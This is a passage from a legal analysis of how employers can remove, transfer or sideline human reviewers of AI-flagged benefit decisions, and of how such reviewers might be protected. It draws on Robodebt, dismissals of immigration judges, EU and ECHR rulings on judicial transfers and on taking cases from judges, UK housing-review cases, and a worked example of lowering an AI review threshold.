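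B would probably win at the first step. A person who only advises a supervisor does not normally exercise significant authority, so B is likely an ordinary employee who keeps the protection of the 1978 Act. But if B held formal hearings before making recommendations, the agency could rely on *Freytag*. There, the Supreme Court treated special trial judges as officers even in cases where they only proposed a decision to another judge, because they ran trials and ruled on evidence.

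Under the Board's reasoning, the reviewer with more power to override therefore has less protection from removal. But A needs more protection than B, because the agency can simply reject B's recommendations and so has more reason to dismiss A. Laws that require human reviewers to have real authority could make reviewers in the federal government easier to dismiss.

*Arthrex* suggests a compromise in which the head of the agency may review A's overrides. A would then have a better claim to protection from dismissal, but might no longer have the final say. This would work tolerably well if the agency head intervened only in public, with written reasons and only to correct errors of law, but badly if the agency head also had a savings target and could quietly restore any flag. Under *Van de Hurk*, the European Court of Human Rights would not accept this kind of power over a tribunal, even if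 it were never used.

An agency would also take a risk by calling its reviewers officers. The Constitution requires the President, a court or the head of a department to appoint inferior officers, but an agency's personnel office may have hired A. The Board cited cases in which courts ordered new hearings because the official who decided the first one had not been validly appointed. If A was an officer, people who lost before A might demand that someone else decide their cases again. An agency with thousands of past decisions to defend may prefer to treat A as an employee.

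The problem is limited to the federal government. Article II does not stop states from protecting their own reviewers, or Congress and the states from protecting reviewers who work for private banks or insurers. Even within the federal government, the Board's reasoning applies only to officers. Members of Congress warn in a brief that millions of federal workers could lose their protection, according to the Office of Senator Chris Van Hollen's *Federal Workforce Caucus Co-Chairs File Amicus Brief Defending Civil Service Protections*. That would require a much broader ruling than *Jackler*, because most of those workers are not officers.

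### Dismissed immigration judges and asylum grant rates

The Justice Department has dismissed dozens of immigration judges since the start of 2025, often citing only Article II or giving no reason. Several have sued, including one who says the department illegally fired her for taking a photograph with the folk singer Joan Baez, according to *Fired Immigration Judge's Bias Suit Can Proceed* (Foretek, 2026).

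Critics suspect that the department has targeted judges who often grant asylum, which is protection for people fleeing persecution. Outsiders can investigate this because the research group TRAC publishes individual judges' asylum decisions. But comparing the average grant rates of dismissed and retained judges can mislead, as an invented example shows.

Suppose there are only two immigration courts. Judges in the city court grant 60% of asylum claims, and judges at a remote detention centre grant 20%, because the people held there have weaker claims and fewer lawyers. Within each court, every judge grants claims at the same rate. The department dismisses 20 judges and keeps 100, as follows:

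| | City court (60% granted) | Detention centre (20% granted) | Average grant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissed judges | 15 | 5 | 50% |
| Retained judges | 40 | 60 | 36% |

The dismissed judges have an average grant rate 14 percentage points higher, although none of them granted asylum more often than the other judges in the same court. These averages are consistent with several explanations. The department may have wanted to shrink the city court, it may have dismissed probationary judges who happened to be concentrated there, or it may have targeted that court because so many people won asylum in it.

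Length of service could similarly distort a real comparison. The government can dismiss probationary employees more easily, and recently hired judges may have different backgrounds from those hired under an earlier administration. The dismissals of Jackler and Jaroch, for example, may have had nothing to do with their rulings. Erbe and colleagues say documents show that the department fired both because it wrongly believed they were on probation.

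A fairer comparison would match dismissed and retained judges in the same court who had served for similar periods and heard similar claims, with the same share of applicants represented by lawyers. If the dismissed judges still had much higher grant rates, that would be real evidence that the rates influenced the dismissals, and the evidence would be stronger if the dismissals soon followed decisions that officials had criticised. Proof of motive would more likely come from emails, draft lists of names and testimony about who chose the names. Nemer may now obtain such evidence about her own dismissal, but an official whom the government can dismiss for any reason will usually have no lawsuit in which to request it.

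The dismissals can also influence the remaining judges, whatever the department's motive. A judge who sees generous colleagues lose their jobs, and hears no explanation, may decide it is safer to refuse a doubtful claim. The Social Security judge who described "defensive adjudication" in the *Heckler* case felt similar pressure from an agency review, even though no judge had lost a job because of it.

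### Terry Carney and Robodebt

The closest precedent for the removal of someone who ruled against an automated decision system comes from Australia. From 2015 to 2019, its government used a scheme known as Robodebt to find and recover overpaid welfare benefits. It used data matching and simple arithmetic, not machine learning, to compare the annual income in a person's tax records with the income the person had reported every two weeks to Centrelink, the benefits agency.

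If the two did not match and the person did not explain the difference, the system often spread the annual income evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned A$13,000 between July and December, lost the job, and claimed benefits from January to June. Averaged over 26 fortnights, the income comes to A$500 a fortnight. The system would calculate that the person had earned A$6,500 while on benefits, when they had earned nothing, and would demand repayment.

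Terry Carney, a law professor, heard appeals against such debts as a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. He had served on the tribunal and its predecessors for almost 40 years. In March 2017 he ruled that averaging could not prove a debt, because the law based each payment on the person's actual earnings in that fortnight. Centrelink had to prove that a debt existed and could not make the claimant disprove it. Carney reached the same conclusion in four more cases that year.

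The government neither appealed these rulings nor stopped the scheme. An appeal would have gone to a higher level of the tribunal, which published its decisions. Decisions at Carney's level were not public, so other people with the same kind of debt could not easily learn that they had a good defence. Centrelink could accept defeat in a handful of cases and keep sending the same demands to everyone else.

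Carney's term ended later in 2017, and the government did not reappoint him. The timing is suspicious, but no public finding establishes that his Robodebt rulings were the reason. Governments let tribunal members' terms expire for many reasons, including to appoint someone new or reward an ally. Non-renewal is hard to challenge because a government that waits for a term to end need not give a reason. To dismiss a member during a term, it must usually give one that a court can examine.

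The government conceded in a court case in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging was unlawful, more than two and a half years after Carney's first ruling. By then it had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from roughly 433,000 people. In July 2023, a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called Robodebt a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that the proposal did not comply with the law, and it criticised officials for failing to act on the tribunal's adverse decisions.

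The commission recommended that officials identify tribunal decisions that raise significant legal issues and report them to senior staff. It also wanted the tribunal to publish significant decisions at the level where Carney had worked, and the government to revive the Administrative Review Council, an expert body that had monitored how well the whole system of administrative decisions worked. These proposals would make it harder for an agency to lose the same argument repeatedly in private, but they would not have secured Carney another term.

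### What the 2024 reform changed

Australia replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal with the Administrative Review Tribunal on 14 October 2024. The government's main complaint about the old tribunal was political patronage. Mark Dreyfus, then Attorney-General, said the previous government had appointed as many as 85 of its former politicians, staff and other associates to the tribunal. The new law requires members to be selected on merit. It also requires the tribunal to publish decisions that reach significant conclusions of law or have significant implications for government policy, and it revived the Administrative Review Council.

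The publication rule would have made Carney's rulings far more useful to other claimants. The merit-based process makes it harder for a minister to replace an inconvenient member with a friend. But members still serve fixed terms, now up to five years, with no right to renewal, so a government that dislikes a member's decisions can decline to reappoint them as long as it fills the vacancy through a proper selection process.

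The reform also showed that a government can remove many decision-makers at once without accusing any of them of wrongdoing. Most members' appointments ended when the old tribunal closed, and those who wanted to continue had to apply to the new one. There was a good case for this after years of patronage. But a less scrupulous government could use the same method against members whose rulings it disliked, and rules that protect members during their terms would not prevent it.

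A single long, non-renewable term would avoid the problem of reappointment, but the tribunal would lose experienced members like Carney. If terms remain renewable, an independent panel could decide on renewal and give written reasons for refusing it. Carney could then have challenged those reasons, and the government would have had to explain why it no longer wanted a member with almost 40 years' experience.

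## Reassigning reviewers and taking cases away from them

A deployer that wants fewer overrides could get them without dismissing a reviewer or waiting for a contract to expire. The benefits agency could move reviewer A to another post, or leave A in the same post but take away the job of reviewing flags. It could take a single file from A and give it to B. It could also change the AI system's settings so that fewer flags reach any reviewer.

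### Why each act can be harmful or justified

Moving A to another post ends A's overrides just as dismissal would, but employers also move people for good reasons. Checking flags all day is tiring, and a reviewer who has upheld thousands of them may stop looking closely, so an agency may rotate its reviewers every year or two. It may also move some when another office has more work.

If the agency withdraws only the reviewing function, A keeps the same title, grade and desk, and has even weaker formal grounds for complaint. Withdrawing the function is right when a fair check has shown that A reviews badly, or when A takes on a task that conflicts with reviewing, such as choosing which claims the system flags.

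Moving a single file from reviewer A to reviewer B can settle the case if the manager knows that A would probably override the AI's flag and B would probably uphold it, even though the move hardly looks like a personnel decision. However, the manager should take the file away if the claimant is A's cousin, and may have to if A is ill.

A change of settings affects A and B alike, without mentioning either by name. It may be sensible if the model has improved, or if reviewers receive more flags than they can read properly.

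### Moving a judge without consent

The most developed law on transfers concerns judges. In August 2018 the president of a Polish regional court moved a judge, known as W.Ż., to another division against his will. The country's judicial council declined to rule on his complaint, and a single Supreme Court judge then dismissed his appeal without seeing the file or hearing him.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that transferring a judge to another court without consent can be a way of controlling what judges decide (*Transfers without consent of a judge from one court to another*, 2021). A transfer changes which cases a judge hears, and it can affect the judge's life and career as much as a disciplinary penalty. A court president therefore needs a legitimate ground, such as the need to distribute staff, and the judge must be able to challenge the order. The court also applied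 the safeguards for disciplinary cases to transfers, so a court president cannot avoid them by calling a penalty a transfer (extracts in *CJEU Case C-487/19 / Judgment*, EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, 2021).

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Bilgen v. Turkey* (2021) concerned Hüseyin Cahit Bilgen, a judge who had presided over a division of the Ankara Administrative Court for seven years. In 2005 Turkey's judicial council moved him to another court in Ankara, and a year later it sent him to Sivas, a lower-ranking district 440 km from his family. When he asked the council to reconsider, it cited only the needs of the public service. He retired early in 2007. As ECHRCaseLaw's *Adverse transfer of judge* explains, he had no way to challenge the transfer in court, and the European Court found that this violated his right of access to a court.

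The ruling does not establish that the council transferred Bilgen to punish him for his judgments, and the council may have had a genuine reason. In May 2005 inspectors had rated him "average", after four ratings of "good", and recommended moving him out of Ankara. But the ministry kept the appraisal form secret, and the government relied on it only when defending the case in Strasbourg. Turkish law also listed a move to a lower-ranking district among its penalties for misconduct, so Bilgen could fairly complain that the transfer made him look guilty of it.

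The same court's reasoning also applies to other public employees. In *Sahin a ostatni*, it repeated that a state may deny civil servants access to a court in such disputes only if national law excludes them and the exclusion has objective grounds. A reviewer at a public agency could use that rule to get a hearing, but would still need a right in national law on which to base the claim.

### Temporary assignments

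Some reviewers are on loan from another department. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a similar arrangement in *WB*, decided in November 2021. Poland's justice minister could temporarily assign, or second, judges to higher criminal courts and could end a secondment at any time. The minister did not publish the criteria for either decision and gave no reasons for ending a secondment.

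The judges had to agree to be seconded, which the CJEU called an important safeguard, but their consent did not protect them from losing the position later. The court reasoned that defendants might suspect a seconded judge of ruling out of fear of being sent back, and that the judge might feel obliged to meet the minister's expectations. The minister was also the chief prosecutor, and so had power over both the prosecutor and the judge in the same trial. The court held that EU law forbids this arrangement. An authority that begins or ends a secondment must apply criteria known in advance and state its reasons.

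A reviewer on loan from the benefits agency's call centre "until further notice" is in much the same position. To stay in the more interesting job, the reviewer needs the continued approval of whoever can end the loan.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) was more tolerant in *Daka*, decided on 1 August 2025. In 2023, the head of Poland's Supreme Court had assigned around 20 judges from other work to its Civil Chamber for three months, on top of their normal caseload. She had not asked for their consent or given reasons, and they could not challenge the order in court. The CJEU nevertheless accepted the assignments in its full judgment, *T.B. and Others v T. S.A. and Others* (2025). The Civil Chamber had a large backlog, national law limited such assignments to six months a year, and the judges kept their rank and their existing cases. Nothing indicated that the head of the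 court had chosen them because of their past positions. The CJEU's press release, *Independence of judges* (2025), confirms that neither the extra work nor the fact that some of it lay outside the judges' specialism changed the outcome.

Filipek's *Decline of Judicial Independence Standards in EU Law* calls the ruling "disturbing" because it accepts a largely discretionary power that judges cannot challenge. The criticism has force because the court itself had to infer the purpose of the assignments from the backlog, and without stated reasons, outsiders cannot easily check how the judges were chosen. But the head of the court could gain little from punishing a critic this way, since the critic would keep every case they already had and return to normal work after three months.

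### Keeping the post but losing the role

On 15 January 2008 the Canadian federal cabinet removed Linda Keen as president of the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, which regulates the country's reactors, but left her a member of the commission. About a month earlier, Parliament had passed a law to restart a reactor that the commission wanted to keep shut until its operator finished safety work.

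Members of the commission serve "during good behaviour", which means the cabinet needs a reason to remove them. Keen's lawyers argued that the president had the same protection, according to a press report reproduced by Canadian Nuclear FAQ. The Federal Court of Canada disagreed in *Linda Keen v. Attorney General of Canada* (2009). It followed earlier rulings that such a president serves "at pleasure", so the cabinet could end the presidency without proving misconduct. *Case Law* (OECD and NEA, 2009), a note in the *Nuclear Law Bulletin*, records that the court found the removal lawful.

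Keen had already resigned as a member in September 2008, although the law fully protected her membership. She wrote in her resignation letter, quoted in CTV News' *Ex-nuclear safety chief resigns from demoted role*, that the post had no job description and no tasks beyond those of a part-time member. She also expected officials and licence applicants to suspect her of bias in every decision.

The case is weaker authority against reviewers than it may appear, because a president runs an organisation and a government can reasonably want to choose who does that. A reviewer who only decides cases is more like the commission's ordinary members. But a rule that protects A's employment without mentioning the reviewing function would leave A as exposed as Keen was.

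American employment law has a way to measure what someone loses when their duties change but their job stays the same on paper. Sheila White operated a forklift and was the only woman in a railway's track maintenance department. After she complained about her supervisor's remarks, the railway suspended him for ten days. It also moved White from the forklift to ordinary track work, which fell within the same job description.

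In *Burlington Northern v. White* (2006), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a jury's finding that moving a worker from a forklift to track work was retaliation. The jury had heard that track work was dirtier and more arduous, and that male colleagues considered the forklift the better job. The Court observed that almost every job includes some duties that are less desirable than others. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Rules That Unlawful Retaliation Under Title VII May Include Actions* reports that an employer's action counts as retaliation if it would have "dissuaded a reasonable worker" from complaining of discrimination.

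Suppose the benefits agency moves A from reviewing flags to answering telephones, at the same grade and pay. Under this standard, A would not need to show a loss of money, only that the move would deter a reasonable reviewer. But this statute, too, protects only people who oppose discrimination. The standard also measures harm to the worker, not to the review. If the agency promoted A to a desirable post, A would have no complaint, even though the overrides would still stop.

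### Taking cases away

In June 1999 the president of a Slovak district court took over another judge's case and decided it the same day. The case concerned a company's enforcement of a claim worth about €2.9 million, and the company was later the applicant in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of DMD Group, a.s. v. Slovakia* (2010). The president ruled in two pages that the method of enforcement was improper, and the company could not appeal. The company believed he had taken over the case to make its claim fail, according to the Council of Europe's *DMD Group, a.s. v. Slovakia*.

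The president gave "a change in the work schedule" as his reason. Four months earlier, he had ordered enforcement cases to be distributed evenly, and between March and mid-July the court moved 348 cases to seven sections, 49 of them to his own. Slovakia's Constitutional Court accepted this explanation by a vote of two to one. The dissenting judge pointed out that the schedule had changed several times that year without an acceptable explanation, and that the president had not redistributed heavier caseloads in other areas of law.

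Levelling the workload is a good reason to move 348 cases, but it does not explain why the president took this one by a separate order on the day he decided it. The European Court of Human Rights found that the reassignment had violated the company's right to a tribunal established by law, according to a Council of Europe summary. The right belonged to the company, not to the judge whose case was taken away. If the benefits agency moved a file from reviewer A to reviewer B to get a different result, the claimant would have the equivalent complaint but would probably never find out about the move.

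*D.K.*, which the CJEU decided on 6 March 2025, concerned an appeal judge in Słupsk, Poland. In October 2021 a committee of court presidents took about 70 pending cases from her. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Independence of judges* (2025), the committee gave no reasons, did not send her the decision and refused to let her see it. Two days later, the president of her court ordered her transfer to a lower division. She believed this was a punishment for questioning whether another judge's appointment was lawful.

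The Court of Justice of the European Union held that national law must set objective criteria for taking cases from a judge and must require reasons. Otherwise, a withdrawal might be a "disguised disciplinary penalty", especially when a transfer follows. The court considered the criterion in Polish law, a "lasting obstacle" to hearing a case, too vague to prevent arbitrary decisions. The EU court did not rule on the transfer. But if the Polish court confirmed the breach, it had to ignore the withdrawal and let the judge keep her cases. This remedy reverses the interference, whereas compensation for a lost job leaves the cases with someone else.

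US law protects administrative law judges more simply, by requiring agencies to assign them cases in rotation where possible. Managers then have fewer chances to choose which judge hears a case, so there is less need to investigate their motives afterwards. Rotation does little to stop a manager who finds a reason to take a case back from a judge.

### A test for reassignment

These rulings suggest six questions to ask about any reassignment. All the rulings except *Burlington Northern* concern judges, so for reviewers they are a guide rather than binding law.

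| Question | Suggests ordinary management | Suggests a penalty | Main rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ordered the move? | Someone with no stake in the reviewer's decisions | Someone who gains if overrides fall | *WB*, *DMD Group* |
| Which criteria existed beforehand? | A written rule that applies to anyone in the same position | None, or a rule vague enough to fit anyone | *WB*, *D.K.* |
| What reasons did the reviewer receive? | Specific reasons at the time | A stock phrase, or reasons that first appear in a lawsuit | *D.K.*, *Bilgen* |
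| How soon after which decisions? | No connection, or many people moved together | Soon after decisions that the employer disliked | *D.K.*, *Daka* |
| What did the reviewer lose? | Little, and only for a time | The role, pending cases, standing or better duties | *W.Ż.*, *Daka*, *Burlington Northern* |
| Who can review the move? | An independent body | Nobody, or the person who ordered it | *W.Ż.*, *Bilgen* |

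Who orders a transfer can matter even if that person is formally a judge. Strasbourg Observers, a blog about the European Court of Human Rights, describes the case of another transferred Polish judge. The court president who approved the transfer had a direct professional connection to the justice ministry and had not obtained the opinion of the court's board. Together with other signs, these facts raised legitimate doubts about whether the transfer was arbitrary.

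Employers tend to give the same empty reasons for reassigning people. The Turkish council cited the needs of the public service, while the Polish and Slovak court presidents both cited "proper functioning". Either phrase could justify moving any judge at any time. Somebody can check a specific reason, such as a backlog of 4,000 files in a named office.

The judges in *Daka* received no reasons and could not challenge the decision in court, but they lost little, whereas the judge in *D.K.* lost about 70 cases. The two rulings are easiest to reconcile if the need for criteria, reasons and review grows with the size of the loss. The CJEU asks whether the arrangements leave room for reasonable doubt, which does not require proof of what the manager was thinking. An employer that keeps a good record can usually remove that doubt.

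### Reviewer A's transfer on two sets of facts

Suppose the agency's written policy moves every reviewer to other work for six months after two years of checking flags, to stop them from getting too used to the system. Reviewer A reaches two years in March, along with four colleagues whose override rates range from 5% to 32%. The staffing office, which has no savings target, sends all five the same notice. Reviewer A happens to have overridden 30 flags a week earlier. A finishes the files already open, keeps the same grade and pay, and has a right to return in September. A staff panel outside the department will hear any objection.

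If the rules for judges applied to A, this transfer would be lawful. The timing looks bad only in isolation. The policy set the date two years before anyone knew about the 30 overrides, so a reviewer who had overridden nothing would have moved on the same day.

Now suppose the agency has no rotation policy. Three days after the 30 overrides, the manager responsible for recovering overpayments moves A to the call centre indefinitely, citing "operational needs". B has reviewed flags for longer but stays. A's six open files go to B, and A can appeal only to the same manager. When A's union asks for an explanation two months later, the agency replies that A was careless.

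This transfer fails on all six questions, but that does not prove retaliation. A did make 12 mistaken overrides, and the manager may sincerely have thought A was careless. The override rate is not evidence of carelessness, though a blind re-check of both A's and B's work, begun before the transfer, would be. If the agency has no such evidence, it should return the role and the six files to A while someone independent investigates.

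### Changing the system's settings

The agency could achieve more by changing the cutoff score for human review than by moving A. Suppose its model now flags 1,000 claims a month and scores each one by estimating the probability that the agency overpaid the claimant. Flags that score below 0.90 go to a reviewer, and the agency automatically demands repayment for the rest. Suppose also that the scores are accurate on average, so that 15% of flags between 0.80 and 0.90 are wrong, 25% of those between 0.70 and 0.80, and so on.

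| Score | Flags | Wrong flags | Reviewed if the threshold is 0.90 | Reviewed if the threshold is 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 1.00 | 300 | 15 | No | No |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 240 | 36 | Yes | No |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 200 | 50 | Yes | No |
| 0.60 to 0.70 | 180 | 63 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.50 to 0.60 | 80 | 36 | Yes | Yes |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 700 flags, 185 wrong | 260 flags, 99 wrong |

When the agency lowers the threshold from 0.90 to 0.70, it removes 440 flags a month from human review, or 63% of those that reviewers used to see. It does this without dismissing, moving or instructing anyone. Of the removed flags, 86 are wrong. If every reviewer caught 90% of wrong flags, as A does, about 77 more people a month would receive a demand for money they did not owe.

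Review might even look more vigorous in its statistics. The remaining flags are the most doubtful ones, so a larger share of them should be overridden. If reviewers overrode 90% of wrong flags and 15% of correct ones, as A did, their override rate would rise from about 35% to 44%, but the number of overrides would fall from about 244 to 113.

The agency may still have a good reason for the change. If it has too few reviewers for 700 flags, they may do better work reviewing only the 260 most doubtful. It can test this by continuing to send a random tenth of the released flags to reviewers. Those 44 flags would include eight or nine wrong ones on average, so the agency would soon learn roughly how many claimants the new threshold leaves with a wrong flag.

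None of the rules on reassignment clearly covers such a change. The rulings on transfers do not apply, because everyone keeps the same post. *D.K.* protects cases that a judge already has, but these flags never reach A. Rotation only determines which reviewer receives a flag, and here no reviewer does. *DMD Group* comes closest, since the court president's new schedule redistributed 348 cases without naming any. But the violation concerned the one case he took for himself. All 348 cases also went to a judge, whereas nobody receives the 440 flags. The Platform Work Directive's ban on adverse treatment would not obviously help either, because a lower threshold treats all overseers alike.

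Data protection law protects the claimants. Once no human sees the 440 flags, the resulting demands are likely to be solely automated decisions, so the agency must meet the GDPR or UK conditions for such decisions. These conditions can restrict the change or soften its effects, but the change does not count as interference with reviewers under them. A safeguard that claimants must request also helps only those who request it. From December 2027, the EU AI Act may also limit the change if the system's provider has specified human review for scores below 0.90, because deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use.

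A lower threshold can also give the agency a reason to transfer A later. At A's pace of about 38 flags a day, 700 flags take about 18 working days and 260 take about seven. The agency could then tell A, truthfully and in writing, that there is no longer enough reviewing to fill the job. Anyone applying the six questions to that transfer would also have to ask them about the threshold.

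## Whether tribunal independence applies to reviewers who are not tribunals

The rulings against arbitrary transfers protect judges. Reviewer A holds no hearings and has no judicial title, so a court would first have to decide whether any of that law applies to A. British courts have faced much the same question in cases without AI, because councils there use their own staff to review decisions about housing and benefits.

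### In-house review of housing and benefits

English councils must find accommodation for some homeless people, but the duty ends if a person refuses a suitable offer. The person can ask for a review by a more senior council officer who took no part in the original decision. After that, they can appeal to the county court, but only on a point of law.

The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, considered this arrangement in *Runa Begum v London Borough of Tower Hamlets* in February 2003. Runa Begum had refused a flat, saying the estate had a reputation for drugs and crime and was close to a friend of her ex-husband. The council's rehousing manager reviewed the offer and rejected both reasons. Estates Gazette (2003) reported that Lord Millett, one of the judges, did not see how the manager could be independent of the council. The judges still held unanimously that the procedure satisfied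 Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, because the county court could review the manager's decision.

Lord Bingham gave three main reasons, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Tsfayo v. the United Kingdom* (2006). First, the scheme shared scarce housing among many people in need. Second, the manager's factual findings were steps towards a broader judgment about local conditions, which required experience in housing. Third, the rules helped ensure that the manager had an open mind and considered what Runa Begum had to say.

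Tiga Tsfayo came to London from Ethiopia to seek asylum, spoke little English and missed the deadline for renewing her housing benefit. To get the benefit for the months she had missed, she had to show "good cause" for the delay. A board of three councillors did not believe her explanation. They found that she must have received letters from the council, although nobody produced one, and she lost £860.

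The council had a financial reason to disbelieve her. Central government normally repaid councils 95% of the housing benefit they paid out, but only 50% when they accepted a late claim. Paying Tsfayo's £860 would have cost the council £430, compared with £43 if she had claimed on time.

The European Court of Human Rights found a violation because the board had decided a simple question of fact that needed no expertise, its members belonged to the council that would have to pay, and the High Court had no power to rehear the evidence. The judgment adopted an English judge's reasoning in an earlier case, *Bewry*, that a fact-finder's connection to one side can influence the findings without showing in the written decision. Reviewer B's reasons for upholding a flag could likewise be clear and consistent with the file, even if B would have overridden the same flag before A's transfer.

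The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Fazia Ali v. the United Kingdom* (2015) limits how far claimants can rely on *Tsfayo*. Ali, a homeless mother of two, refused a flat in Birmingham. The council said it had sent her a written offer, as the law required, with a warning that refusing would end its duty to house her. Ali denied receiving the letter. A council review officer telephoned her and understood her to say it had arrived, but Ali maintained she had been thinking of a different offer. The officer ruled against her, and the county court judge declined to hear evidence on whether she had received the letter.

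In the UK Supreme Court's *Tomlinson and others (FC) (Appellants) v Birmingham City Council (Respondents)* (2010), Ali lost because the judges held that Article 6 did not cover this kind of housing assistance. The Strasbourg court held that Article 6 did apply, but still ruled against her. It said that in a welfare scheme with "a multitude of small cases", a court need not rehear witnesses if officials have already made a proper enquiry into the facts. It emphasised that the reviewing officer was senior to the original decision-maker, had no previous involvement, and had to consider Ali's representations and give reasons. It also found no cause to doubt the officer's impartiality, whereas the councillors in *Tsfayo* had a direct financial interest.

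Ali's case was weak on its facts. She had visited the flat and turned it down for reasons unrelated to the letter, so its absence had probably made no difference. The ruling means that a simple factual dispute alone will not bring a welfare case within *Tsfayo*. It does not establish that an in-house reviewer may conclusively settle any disputed fact on which someone's income depends.

The distinction between simple facts and broader judgments would also be hard to apply to AI decisions. Whether a claimant reported a pay rise on time is a simple fact, but whether two claimants live together as a couple depends on many small facts and how the reviewer weighs them. The English Court of Appeal had warned in Ali's case that different rights of appeal for the two kinds of question would cause endless argument about which kind was in dispute.

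*Ali* gives public agencies a reason not to interfere with their reviewers. A court may accept limited review of the facts only if somebody at the agency has properly enquired into them, and a reviewer with a few seconds for each file cannot do so. The officer's impartiality also mattered. The British government had argued that housing officers, unlike councillors, had no financial responsibility for the council. Reviewer B has none either, but B acquires a personal interest in upholding flags if B could lose the job for overriding them. An agency that punishes overrides therefore weakens its own defence against claimants. This is an inference from *Ali*, and none of these courts had to consider a reviewer under such a threat.

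The power to take a case away also affects a reviewer's independence. In *Bryan* (1995), a planning inspector followed a careful procedure and had a duty to judge independently. The Strasbourg court still held that he lacked the appearance of independence because a minister could withdraw a case from him, even though ministers did so only in exceptional circumstances. The court again found no violation, because the High Court could review the inspector's decision. A claimant whose file the agency moved from one reviewer to another could cite the finding on independence, and the agency could cite the finding of no violation.

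### A tenancy arbitrator in British Columbia

People affected by decisions brought the British cases, so reviewers could benefit from them only indirectly. In *McKenzie*, the decision-maker herself sued. Mary McKenzie had settled disputes between landlords and tenants in British Columbia since 1994. In April 2005 a minister ended her appointment without notice, more than three and a half years before her term was due to end. The province relied on a statute that let it do this if it paid up to 12 months' compensation. A separate tenancy statute allowed the minister to dismiss an arbitrator "for cause".

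The province conceded that it had treated McKenzie unfairly, which was enough to restore her appointment. Justice McEwan of the Supreme Court of British Columbia went further and held that the two statutes, read together, did not clearly permit dismissal without cause in the middle of a term. He added that the constitution would forbid such a power over tenancy arbitrators even if the legislature had expressed it clearly.

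McEwan based the constitutional ruling on arbitrators' work. They applied the law to disputes between private people, and the legislature had taken that work directly from the courts. The province replied that arbitrators were part-time and had a government employee supervising them. McEwan was not persuaded, because "the structure does not define the function". He thought it illogical that a decision-maker should need independence in a building called a court but not in one called a tribunal.

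Reviewers could use this reasoning to argue that their job title should not matter. But McEwan distinguished work that could return to the courts, such as tenancy disputes, from work that courts can only supervise, such as liquor licensing. Agency staff have usually decided whether to demand repayment of a benefit, so A's work is probably the kind that courts can only supervise. A reviewer who hears a claimant's appeal against such a demand has a better case, since a court or tribunal could do the same work.

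The constitutional part of *McKenzie* now carries little weight. British Columbia's Court of Appeal treated the question as moot in October 2007, meaning that it no longer needed an answer, and the Supreme Court of Canada refused McKenzie permission to appeal. Four months before McEwan's judgment, the province's legislature had already passed the *Tenancy Statutes Amendment Act, 2006*, which repealed the definition of "arbitrator"; a legislature can abolish a role even if the people who hold it are protected.

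### Neutral decision-makers who are not judges

American courts have been more willing to require neutrality from officials who are not judges. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City had stopped people's welfare payments without first giving them a hearing in person. The U.S. Supreme Court held that due process required a hearing before payments stopped, and that "an impartial decision maker is essential". The hearing did not have to resemble a trial. A welfare official could conduct it, even with some prior knowledge of the case, but not if they had taken part in the decision under review. The official had to decide on the evidence presented at the hearing and give reasons.

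New York already offered a later full hearing before an independent state officer. The court considered this too late, because people entitled to welfare might have nothing to live on while they waited.

*Morrissey v. Brewer* (1972) concerned two men whom Iowa had returned to prison for violating their parole. The court required two stages of review. Soon after the arrest, someone other than the parole officer who reported the violation must check whether there is reasonable cause to believe it happened. Another parole officer may do this. Later, a "neutral and detached" body must make the final decision, and its members need not be judges or lawyers.

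These rulings help reviewers because the neutrality they require does not depend on holding judicial office. Under *Goldberg*, an agency could not ask the employee who approved a demand for repayment to review it as well. There is a good argument that it also could not ask the manager who chose the risk score that triggered the demand. But this neutrality is limited, because neither ruling protected the decision-maker from dismissal or transfer. An agency could comply by choosing a colleague from the same office, even if both employees answered to a manager with a savings target.

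### The EU test for a court or tribunal

A national court or tribunal may ask the EU Court of Justice to interpret EU rules, so the Court has had to decide which bodies count as courts or tribunals. In *Dorsch Consult* (1997), it considered whether a body was established by law and permanent, whether the parties had to use it, whether it heard both sides, whether it applied rules of law, and whether it was independent. The Court accepted a German board that reviewed the award of public contracts, and added that hearing both sides was not an absolute requirement.

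The court applied the independence requirement more strictly in *Banco de Santander* (2020). Spain's central tax tribunal heard taxpayers' complaints against the tax authorities but belonged to the finance ministry. The government appointed its members and could remove them, and no specific law limited the grounds for removal. The ministry's director of taxation could challenge certain decisions before a special chamber and then sit in that chamber. The court held that the body was not a tribunal for this purpose, although it had accepted similar Spanish bodies in 2000.

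Reviewer A would clearly fail this test. No law establishes A's role as a permanent institution, claimants do not bring their disputes to A, and the agency can end the role. But failing the test does not entitle A to more independence. In *Banco de Santander*, the tax tribunal did not qualify as a tribunal because it lacked independence, and the remedy for taxpayers was to go on to a court. If only bodies that passed the test deserved protection, a deployer could avoid protecting its reviewers by keeping them dependent. The case is more useful as a standard for people whom another rule already requires to be independent. They do not meet it if their employer can remove them without grounds fixed in advance.

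### The argument for extending the safeguards

None of these precedents gives A the rights of a tribunal member. A lawyer could still combine them into an argument for extending at least some of the safeguards:

1. The reviewer determines a person's rights.
2. No other human finds the facts.
3. Later review cannot cure a finding that the reviewer made under pressure.
4. The safeguards must therefore attach to the reviewer.

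A reviewer determines someone's rights under Article 6 only if there is a genuine dispute about a legal right and the proceedings are directly decisive for it. A benefit claimant's appeal fits this description well, but a bank's review of a loan application usually does not, because an applicant has no general right to a loan.

Reviewers who act before a decision takes effect are harder to classify. When A examines a flag, the claimant may not know about it, so there is no dispute yet. In the housing cases, nobody expected the official who made the original decision to be independent, and A would resemble that official. A could argue that the AI system made the original decision and that A reviewed it. This argument is stronger if the agency would have demanded the money automatically had A done nothing.

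Reviewers who monitor a system do not satisfy this premise. A reviewer who suspends a faulty benefits model may help thousands of claimants, but does not decide what any one of them is owed.

The claim that no other human finds the facts applies best to A and B. It also applies to an appeal reviewer if the system made the first decision alone, but not if another employee has already investigated. A monitor seldom finds the facts of individual cases. If nobody else does either, making the monitor more independent will not provide that fact-finding.

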